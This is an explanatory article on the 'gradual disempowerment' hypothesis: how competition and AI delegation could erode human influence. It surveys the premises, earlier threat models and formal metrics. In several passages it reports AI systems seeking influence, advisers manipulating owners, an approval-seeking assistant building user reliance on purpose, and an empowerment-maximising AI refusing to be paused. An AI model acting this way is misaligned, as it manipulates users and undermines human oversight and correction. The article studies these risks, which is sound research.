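# Gradual disempowerment: how competition and advanced AI could erode human influence over economies, cultures and states

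## What the claim is and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their civilisation step by step, without a machine revolt, because firms, governments and other organisations keep replacing human work and judgement with cheaper, faster artificial intelligence (AI). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the loss could become permanent and even end in human extinction. Their main reason is that modern societies look after people largely because they need them.

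Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly pursuing their own interests, produce, transport and serve it. These workers don't have to care about the coffee drinker. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do work that someone will pay for. If machines did her job and most others more cheaply, people like her would lose their wages, and nothing in the supply chain would ensure that they still got coffee. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real markets, including the coffee trade, have monopolies, side effects on third parties and state intervention.

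### The six premises

Put in other words than the authors' own, the argument runs as follows.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which respond to what people do and in turn shape everyone's future. At present these systems mostly deliver what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. One is explicit control, the deliberate steering that people do when they vote, buy or strike. The other is implicit alignment: a system that runs on human labour and thought has to keep the people who supply them reasonably well served. Nobody has ever seen a society without implicit alignment, so its importance is easy to miss.
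3. If societal systems come to need less human labour and thought, both explicit control and implicit alignment weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, which widens the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest. Money buys influence over law, for instance, and favourable law makes more money.
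6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme they could no longer feed or protect themselves.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the world as it has been, so historians and economists can check them. Premise 3 is conditional, and the list does not include the claim that AI will replace people. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that claim separately, saying that competition will drive the replacement because a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose to a rival that does not. Premise 4 makes the problem worse, but the argument could hold without it. Premise 5 is a reply to the hope that a well-functioning state or culture would correct an economy that had gone wrong.

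The part of premise 3 about explicit control is probably the most disputable step. A strike loses its force once machines can replace the strikers, but a person's vote counts the same with or without a job. Someone who thinks institutions have kept serving people more because of elections and courts than because of economic need can therefore accept that machines will do most of the work and still expect people to stay in charge.

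Gradual Disempowerment claims less than readers tend to think. Individuals and institutions following their own local incentives would be enough to cause the loss of human influence, without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Many small shifts could add up to the same loss without a sudden leap in capability. The paper leaves aside, in a footnote, whether present institutions are just, and notes in the main text that the same systems have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. It argues that even the worst regimes ran on human labour, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. It does not call the loss inevitable and holds that people can still intervene, but adds that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

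### Notions the argument uses

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. "AI agent" is a narrower term for a system that works towards a given goal by itself through a series of steps, such as finding a supplier, placing the order and paying the bill.

"Alignment" has two meanings here. AI researchers usually mean that an AI system behaves in accordance with the values of some person or body. Kulveit and colleagues extend the word to economies, cultures and states, where it means how far the system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. An AI system can be aligned in the first sense while the economy around it is not aligned in the second, so confusing the two makes the whole argument look contradictory.

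A thought experiment in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the difference. The owner of a hammer factory likes his workers, has known their families for years and would rather keep his staff. Then a technology company brings out robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office for far less than the staff cost. His competitor buys the machines and customers want the cheapest hammer, so he buys the machines too. If every other employer in town does the same, the townspeople have no wages and the local economy no longer serves them, even though every machine does what its owner asks.

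*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Such a catastrophe can leave everyone alive, but it must be irreversible, so a bad century that people could later undo would not qualify. This makes premise 6 hard to establish, because it is easier to show that people would lose influence than to show that they could never get it back.

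Most work on catastrophic AI risk has focused on two other scenarios. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to carry out a cyberattack or create a new biological weapon. In sudden takeover, an AI system with its own aims behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control. In both cases a particular person or system is to blame, so researchers typically test whether a model deceives its overseers or has dangerous abilities. Every AI system in an economy could pass those tests while people still gradually lost influence over that economy.

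### Earlier versions of the idea

Nick Bostrom in 2002 and Scott Alexander in 2016 described competition wearing away what people value, before the worry was called gradual disempowerment. The closest precursor within AI safety is Christiano's *What failure looks like*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Christiano thought failure probably would not look like a powerful, malicious machine taking its makers by surprise, and he offered a two-part story instead.

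The first part concerns measurement. A campaigner who wants a man to vote for a certain candidate can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether that vote would help create the society the man wants. In machine learning, software improves by trying huge numbers of strategies against a score, so it helps far more with goals that are easy to measure than with the goals behind them. For example, it helps more with reducing reported crimes than actual crimes, and more with increasing wealth on paper than real control over resources. For a time people notice the gap and repair the measures, but eventually the repairs become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Machines take over that job, and they too work towards something measurable. Police forces then reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and investors "own" profitable companies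 while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect on the world. People do get richer for a while, so informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and they may never agree that it has. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

The second part is more violent. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gains influence. Such systems stay useful and seem harmless until a shock, perhaps a war or natural disaster, sets off a series of automation failures from which people cannot recover.

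Much of the first part reappears in the 2025 paper, but the post and the paper rest on different assumptions. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of making AI that does what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues say their problem would remain even if researchers solved intent alignment. Christiano's post is therefore good evidence that the slow form of the worry predates the 2025 paper, but much weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim.

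In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, raised an early objection to the word "gradual". He complained that the story obscured its ending, in which AI systems control armed force and people can no longer fight back. He also thought a state of partial human control would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right about the instability, a long decline in which people keep partial control is the least likely path. Christiano accepted that he had not made the ending clear. He added that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps on the order of a year before a robot takeover, and that he thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

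In June 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who later co-wrote the 2025 paper, came closer to the economic core of the argument. They list "economic displacement of humans" among the social conditions that could lead to extinction, because it would leave most people with no power to bid for the survival of their own species. In their scenario, AI first replaces workers, until non-human entities carry out most trade and consumption. They write that this is bleak but does not yet threaten survival. Autonomous corporations then outcompete human-run ones and spread from finance and logistics into mining, oil and forestry. Once some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans have no leverage because they have nothing left to trade. The machine economy is then what Critch and Krueger call prepotent, meaning that it changes the Earth at least as much as humanity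 has and that no group of people could stop it, even if they all agreed to. Humans need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, and an economy that doesn't need humans would by default use up or pollute some of what they depend on.

Critch and Krueger list "human enfeeblement" separately. As machines take over labour, people may grow physically and mentally weaker, and then mismanage dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger present all this as a set of risks to guard against and expressly decline to forecast it. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, however, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity, after developing AI of general human-level ability, gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is his own judgement, and the quoted passage gives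 no model to support it.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a related position by studying social harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job loss, which writers on existential risk had mostly treated as a separate and lesser subject. She contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe arrives in one abrupt event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken the whole system "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, in which a disturbance spreads through connected systems and feedback amplifies it until, past some threshold, a small further disturbance causes a large change. Her example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible.

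Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment both describe slow processes, but hers ends in breakdown, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe need not. Output may grow, crime may fall and services may improve while people have less and less say in any of it. A government that watched only for signs of fragility could miss this entirely. The final version of Kasirzadeh's article, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and other philosophers have begun to use its distinction. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on it to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne omits some of the ways an existential threat could come about.

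Economists had already asked what AI might do to wages, and scholars of culture had asked what it might do to the spread of ideas. In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues brought the economy, culture and the state into one argument, claiming that dependence on people had kept all three aligned with human interests.

### Reception, and how near the premises are

A version of the paper appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Position" marks a paper that argues for a view. Its acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth the field's attention, but not that they confirmed it.

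In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the problem potentially very important but says its staff feel very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are. One reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might help people solve this problem if its other dangers are avoided. In July 2026 Homeland Security News Wire carried *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND, who had worked with a mathematician there to model how AI could erode human agency. He thought losing agency might feel like a convenience. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News, which quoted Jan Kulveit and Jay Chooi. Chooi, who heads a company that tracks robot capabilities, put gradual disempowerment at the top of his list of worries.

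The same CBS News article says AI increasingly excels at research-level mathematics, hard science, coding, writing, art and music, and that new assistants from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI arrive almost daily. It is more cautious about the condition that matters most for premise 3, that societal systems stop needing human work and thought. It says models "may soon" be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that advances in robotics could extend this to packing boxes, building houses and mining. The factory with no human staff is a thought experiment, and people still take part in all or most decisions in war. Premise 3 is therefore closest to being true for work done on a screen, and is still a forecast for whole companies, armies and governments. Even for screen work, a firm that gives its employees an AI assistant may need those employees as much as before.

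## What counts as losing power

A hypothetical town makes 100 yes-or-no decisions a year, on matters such as bus fares, building permits and school hours. Software recommends an answer to each one, and the council signs every recommendation. A survey afterwards finds that 95 of the decisions match what most residents wanted, so satisfaction is 95%. But if the residents had wanted the opposite in all 100 cases, only 20 decisions would have come out differently, so their influence is 20%.

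Suppose those 20 are all among the 95 popular decisions. If residents had wanted the opposite, they would have got what they wanted only 25 times, counting the 20 decisions that would have changed and the five that were originally unpopular. The other 75 popular decisions did not depend on what residents wanted. Perhaps the software picks whatever costs least, and this year the cheapest option was usually the popular one.

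Influence is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. People easily confuse it with preference satisfaction, which only means that they got what they wanted. Influence also differs from formal authority, the legal right to decide, which the council has in all 100 cases, much as a constitutional monarch signs every law. Welfare, or how well people's lives go, is also separate, since residents who get the cheap coal heating they want may damage their lungs.

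The town is aligned in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues apply to economies and states, but perhaps only for now, because nothing would correct its decisions if the cheapest option stopped being the popular one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment, likewise allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, after losing their influence. It calls the loss permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain that influence.

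This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had wanted something else. A researcher has to find cases where opinion shifted and check whether decisions followed. One voter hardly ever changes an election, so the definition works only for wishes that many people share, and it doesn't specify whose wishes those are. The town's 20% could belong entirely to ten landowners. Manipulation is a harder problem, because the number is meaningful only if the wishes are people's own. If the software also ran the local news feed and used it to persuade residents to want whatever it was about to recommend, decisions might follow their wishes perfectly and their measured influence would be 100%.

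### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, and apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state in turn. Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

A relative loss of power could become an absolute one. In an invented example, people's total income triples from 100 to 300 while the whole economy, including machine-run firms that trade with one another, grows from 100 to 10,000. People's share of spending falls from 100% to 3%. They have lost little if the machine-run firms buy only things that no person wants, but if those firms compete with them for farmland, electricity or legislators' attention, an income of 300 may no longer buy enough to eat.

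An heir with a good trustee has almost no say in how her money is invested, and is probably richer for it. Few people would call her disempowered, because the trustee has a legal duty to act for her and a court can remove him if he cheats. Without a court to go to, she would be in a much worse position even though her income would be the same.

Unlike the heir, a patient who follows her doctor's advice can refuse it at any point. She takes the pills because she trusts the doctor, and the treatment would stop if she wanted it to, so she has a great deal of influence even though she leaves the decisions to someone else. Deference alone is therefore poor evidence of lost power. It becomes a problem when the doctor is also her only source of information about her illness, because then she can't tell when to refuse.

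Well-fed farm animals are hard to classify as either relatively or absolutely disempowered. A dairy cow may have food, shelter and a vet, which sounds like relative disempowerment at worst. But she can't secure any of it. The farmer feeds her while her milk is profitable and sends her to slaughter when it isn't. If "secure" means being able to make sure of something, she is absolutely disempowered even when well fed, and so would people be if they lived on a generous allowance they had no means of defending. Her case also suggests that being needed is limited protection, since farmers' need for cows has kept cows alive without giving them any freedom.

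Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with Indigenous cultures that flourish yet remain marginal in the wider world. Such a community may run its own schools and ceremonies and have as much influence as it wants over the things it cares about most, so its members might reasonably object to being called disempowered. They are more vulnerable when something they value depends on outsiders. If a mining company wants the community's land, the community needs enough power to stop the mine, and its share of global culture is little guide to whether it has that power. A small share of influence may be tolerable for people whose position is secure, but it also makes that security harder to maintain.

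### Is handing over decisions a loss at all?

Kulveit and colleagues treat a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe, even if people remain comfortable, because human potential would be lost too. People who can't change the direction of their civilisation can't correct its mistakes or try a way of living that nobody has thought of yet.

Tom Davidson, another writer on AI risk, thinks the paper is too quick to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He argues that properly aligned AI could do better on every count, and that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments may come to see human decision-making as a security risk. Davidson thinks those governments might be right, and compares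 leaving decisions to humans to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares much less about who makes decisions than about whether they are good for people, or what people would have wanted.

Those two standards can give different answers, and much of the disagreement is about cases where they do. If AI did whatever people wanted, and changed course when they changed their minds, people would keep their influence even if they never made a decision themselves, so by the definition above they would have lost nothing. They would have no influence if AI did what was good for them regardless of what they wanted. The ten-year-old comparison supports this second arrangement, but parents hold that kind of power only until the child grows up, and the law lets a court take it away sooner.

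Davidson still has a good reply to the appeal to lost potential. People who keep control can waste that potential too, for example by starting a nuclear war that a better judge would have avoided. How the two risks compare depends on how sure anyone can be that the AI is aligned, and Davidson objects to the view that people should stay in charge even after strong evidence of deep alignment. If people can reverse a handover, they can keep collecting such evidence. An irreversible handover needs a much stronger justification because it depends entirely on the evidence they had at the time.

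People may keep the legal right to take decisions back from AI but lose the influence to do so. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND gave three reasons why lost agency might not return. AI systems already in control would have to choose to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every organisation that relies on it would be very costly and complicated.

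### Counting who decides

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and turns this into a metric that an AI system could try to increase. This is close to influence as defined here, because it covers goals that people might have had as well as the ones they have. The paper acknowledges that the metric does not yet cover a person's ability to affect what other people can achieve, which is a large part of political power. An AI system trying to increase the metric might also manipulate people's beliefs, and sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

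*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts with groups, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many opinions into one decision. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who settle the matter when they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. For example, if a bank's credit committee has five people and decides by majority, any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition. The committee therefore has ten such coalitions, all made up entirely of humans.

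Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can erode this power.

- **Human disenfranchisement.** The bank lets software settle all small loans, so for those loans no decisive coalition contains a person.
- **AI enfranchisement.** The bank gives three of the five seats to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but one now consists only of machines and none consists only of people. The machines can approve a loan by themselves, and the two remaining people can't.
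- **Agenda control.** All five members are human, but software picks which 20 of 400 applications they see. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three, since people never hear about the options that the AI left out.

The proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. An organisation could track all three over the years. Moon and Boudreaux offer the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, as a marker of how close a society is to the point of no return. But if that coalition were a junta of three generals, power would be concentrated while people remained in charge. The end state is also irreversible only if nobody can change the rule that gives one coalition every decision, which depends more on skills, costs and force than on the mathematics.

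A table of coalitions would also show no problem if all five committee members accepted whatever the software advised. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a single AI system handles. Overrides may become rarer because people have stopped checking or because the advice has improved.

### Losing power to an adviser

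*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this kind of reliance for one person and an AI that can only talk. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later her goals haven't changed, but she follows the assistant turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone.

The central quantity, ε, is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice in about 63% of their behaviour after 100 exchanges.

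Oberman measures the person's power by what she can still guarantee even if the adviser says the worst thing it could. He takes this from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind. The disempowerment index adds displacement, which is how far past advice has already moved the person into a worse position, to channel loss, which is how much less she can guarantee because she now follows advice. It then subtracts a credit for the good that the adviser's actual advice does.

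Suppose a woman could once secure a life worth 100 points on her own. Past advice has reduced that to 90, and because she habitually follows advice, a hostile adviser could push her down to 60. The advice she actually gets is excellent, and she ends up with 105. Her index is 10 + 30 − 45, or −5, so she counts as slightly better off than before she had an adviser. Like the heir, she is doing well but depends on someone else's goodwill, and the total doesn't show this dependence. Anyone using the index to look for lost influence should read the channel loss separately.

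The paper also shows why an adviser that seeks approval might build reliance. In Oberman's smallest example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and raises it by 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 if 14 rounds remain, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 if 15 remain. So the adviser's best strategy is to answer honestly throughout a 15-round session but to start building reliance in a 16-round one.

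These results come from a model whose numbers Oberman chose. The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it. She never uses it to form a better plan of her own, though helping people do that is a large part of what advice is for. Her unaided skills also don't decay. Oberman limits his guarantees to a single relationship and leaves the question of whole societies to Kulveit and colleagues.

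### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

One study of AI assistant transcripts defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. Reality distortion potential includes cases where an assistant confirms a user's belief that government agents are stalking him. Value judgement distortion potential includes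 cases where it declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave. Action distortion potential includes cases where it writes complete romantic messages, which the user then sends.

One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reported severe potential in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, with mild potential in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

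Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't explain the whole increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have grown more open about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, but much less often than average when they had visibly acted against their values.

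The figures are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none". The counts of actual harm are probably too low because they include only users who gave some sign of it in the same conversation. The rates might also be quite different for another company's assistant.

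The study doesn't measure people's influence over society. Under its definition, even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values. People who let an assistant write their love letters might still vote out their government without difficulty. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest that the two might be connected at work, if people using assistants outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects their values less faithfully. That can't be tested with the chats in the study, which also wouldn't include a clerk whose firm has replaced her with an AI agent. The chats are relevant to manipulation, though, because they show that an assistant can sometimes shape what a person believes and wants, and that the person may like it.

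### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each societal system. Most track how much AI does, which is easier to measure than how much people could change those systems.

| System | Proposed indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output, separate from the shares of labour and capital | Whether AI spends as its owners wish, or steers owners who still hold the money |
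| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Managers who choose from a shortlist that AI drew up |
| Economy | Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Supervisors who approve everything |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | AI that decides which human work people see |
| Culture | How far people rely on AI for company and emotional support | Influence on people who have no such tie |
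| State | Complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can follow it | Short, clear laws that opaque software enforces |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Whether officials can still refuse its advice |
| State | How well democratic procedures change outcomes | Voters whose wishes AI has already shaped |

The same counts can raise false alarms. AI's share of output would rise sharply in a country where AI did all the work, even if it followed every instruction. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as a research priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI alone, nobody has produced a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests following the same systems over long periods to try to infer a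 loss of control before the worst effects arrive.

The indicator for democratic procedures comes closest to measuring influence, because it tracks whether outcomes change when voters' views do. It is also slow, because it works only when public opinion has shifted on something that officials and their software would not have changed anyway, and a country may need several elections to produce enough such cases.

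## How competition produces outcomes that no participant wants

In a multipolar trap, each competitor makes the choice that is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Suppose two delivery companies compete in the same city. Each can keep people in charge of its prices, routes and hiring, or hand those decisions to AI. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything the owners care about. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

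| | B keeps humans in charge | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A delegates to AI** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to keep its managers, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by delegating, because faster decisions win over B's customers. If A expects B to delegate, A gets 0 by keeping them and 2 by delegating. Delegating gains A two points whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept their managers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

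Both companies lose because the benefit of being faster than a rival disappears once the rival is equally fast, while the drawbacks of delegating remain. Neither company has managers who would catch the software's mistakes, and both now sell to a city with fewer wage earners. Someone who thinks these drawbacks are small might put 4, 4 in the bottom right-hand cell. Both companies would still delegate, but they would be better off for it. The table therefore shows that companies may delegate even when it harms them, but it can't show that delegation is harmful.

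The table also leaves out everyone except the owners. If delegation earned each company 4 while their dispatchers lost their jobs, the owners would have no reason to want joint restraint, and the dispatchers would have an ordinary conflict of interest with their employers. The table also covers only a single decision, so it omits the options available to rivals who meet repeatedly or can sign a binding treaty.

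### Selection without bad choices

Selection is change in a population that happens because some kinds of firm, state or idea grow faster than others, whatever anyone intends. It doesn't require anyone to weigh up the options and give in to pressure, as somebody at each company in the table does.

Suppose firms that delegate to AI hold 1% of a market and grow by 20% a year. The other 99% belongs to firms that will never delegate, and they grow by 5%. Each year the ratio of delegating to non-delegating business rises by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or about 1.143. It starts at 1/99, so the two groups are equal after t years, where

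1.143^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.143 ≈ 34.

After ten years the delegating firms hold less than 4% of the market, which an observer could easily dismiss. Their share grows to about 13% after 20 years, half after 34 and 89% after 50, without any manager changing her mind. The human-run firms are disempowered only in relative terms, because they grow while losing market share. By year 34 they are about five times their original size, and each firm's accounts would show steady growth.

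The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates and less on the delegating firms' initial market share. If these firms grew by 7% instead of 20%, they would need about 244 years to reach half the market, and laws, tastes and technology would change many times before then. Starting with 10% of the market instead of 1%, at the original growth rates, would shorten the time from 34 years to 16.

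Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect AI to have a large advantage over human workers. Human expertise takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also deal with minimum wages, safety standards, payroll contributions and income tax, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Legislators could remove much of this second advantage by changing the tax system, but they could do little about the first.

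Choice under pressure and selection call for different responses. If a company delegates because it fears its rival, removing that fear might lead it to stop. Selection is harder to stop by persuasion, because the calculation above already starts with 99 firms in every 100 keeping humans in charge. In real markets the two processes usually work together. Managers notice which competitors are growing and copy them, so a practice can spread much faster than the firms that began it can grow.

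### What "no one endorses" can mean

People who write about these traps often say that no one endorses the result. They may mean that it is worse for everyone involved than some alternative they could have reached, as it is for the two delivery companies. They may mean only that most of the people affected reject it, although some gain. Or they may mean that people accept it now but would reject it if they knew more and thought it over.

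An arms race can leave every country in it worse off. If two hostile countries both double their stock of missiles, neither gains an advantage and both have less money for hospitals. Missile manufacturers do well, so not everyone in each country loses. But the two countries may have been unable to keep to a lower level if either could cheat without the other noticing.

Tobacco companies' owners profit from marketing, but part of it still has the structure of the payoff table. When two brands advertise to win each other's smokers, their efforts largely cancel out, and both would save money if neither advertised. Advertising that recruits new smokers, however, enriches the whole industry. The objection to it is that most people, including many smokers, would prefer a world without it.

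It is doubtful that even a majority of participants reject factory farming. Competition restricts a farmer who wants to give her hens more space, because she has to charge more and may lose her supermarket contract. But shoppers get cheap eggs and keep buying them. Critics reply that shoppers would reject the system if they saw the sheds and thought carefully about the animals. But nobody can observe what a whole population would conclude on reflection, and some people who know the sheds well still defend them.

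Gradual disempowerment could fit any of these descriptions, depending on how far it goes. Human extinction would be worse for everyone if people could have avoided it. A future in which people are rich but have no influence is harder to classify. Some owners of AI companies might gain from it for decades, and Tom Davidson, who sees a case for handing control to well-aligned AI, might endorse some versions of it after much reflection. Showing that rival firms are caught in a trap is therefore not enough to show that humanity would reject the outcome.

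### Rats, sweatshops and minds without hobbies

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gathered fourteen examples of multipolar traps. He borrowed Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg to stand for destructive competition that nobody controls.

In one fable, rats live on an island full of food and at first have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short, and then a group that gives up art to forage raises slightly more young than its neighbours. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that revives the habit dies out. Similarly, a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more would have to raise his prices, and would then lose his business to cheaper rivals. In both cases, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Once they have all done so,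 the advantage disappears and they have all lost what they sacrificed.

Alexander distinguishes these cases from milder ones, in which competition doesn't reduce anyone to bare survival but nobody can reform the system alone. In his example, only 9% of Americans liked Congress, but 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Members of Congress who win favours for their districts at the country's expense keep their seats, so disapproval of Congress changes little.

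Not all of his examples have the structure of the payoff table. In one, a country's citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it out of fear of the others. A citizen would stop obeying if she were sure that the others would too, so a trusted announcement might be enough to end the practice. In the payoff table, Company A would still delegate if it were sure that B would hold back, because that is when it gains most from delegating.

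The essay makes its case through many examples, some of which are fables or contested history. One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, accepts that incentives cause many problems but considers Alexander too pessimistic. It suggests that his conclusions depend on people being 100% selfish, and that if they were only 95% selfish, that would do a lot of good.

We can test this with the payoff table. Suppose A gives 95% of the weight to its own payoff and 5% to B's. If B holds back, delegating is now worth 4.75 to A and restraint is worth 3. If B delegates, delegating is worth 2 and restraint 0.25. A still delegates, and would do so unless it gave B's payoff more than 40% of the weight. A small amount of kindness works much better when the harm falls on many people. If A's decision to delegate also cost each of 1,000 residents 0.1 points, the total harm would be 100 points. At a 5% weight, that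 would count as 5 points to A, which is more than it gains by delegating. Selection remains a problem, however, because a company that holds back out of kindness loses ground to one that doesn't.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored where selection might lead in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Some replace parts of their own thinking with more efficient specialised modules, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. In another scenario, minds that spend time on humour, art, play and friendship multiply more slowly than minds that only work. Civilisation might then become richer and more complex while losing every kind of being whose life people would consider worth living. Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, to counter the assumption that evolution tends towards better forms of life.

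Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to solve global coordination problems and keep selection in check. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system or a set of norms with effective means of enforcement. But a bad singleton might last forever, and Bostrom counts a stable totalitarian world government as an existential risk. The collection of extracts *Notes From Moloch* includes a passage in which Alexander describes a similar trade-off, between a central authority that might turn out like Stalin's and a freedom that leaves people stuck in every trap. Dictatorship also isn't a reliable way out, because a dictator still has to compete for the loyalty of his generals and officials.

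### Competition between states

Scholars have long disagreed about how much technology, rather than human choice, shapes a society. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. A town can ban cars from its centre, for example, but a country that banned engines would soon have trouble feeding and defending itself. Dafoe explained this with "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last.

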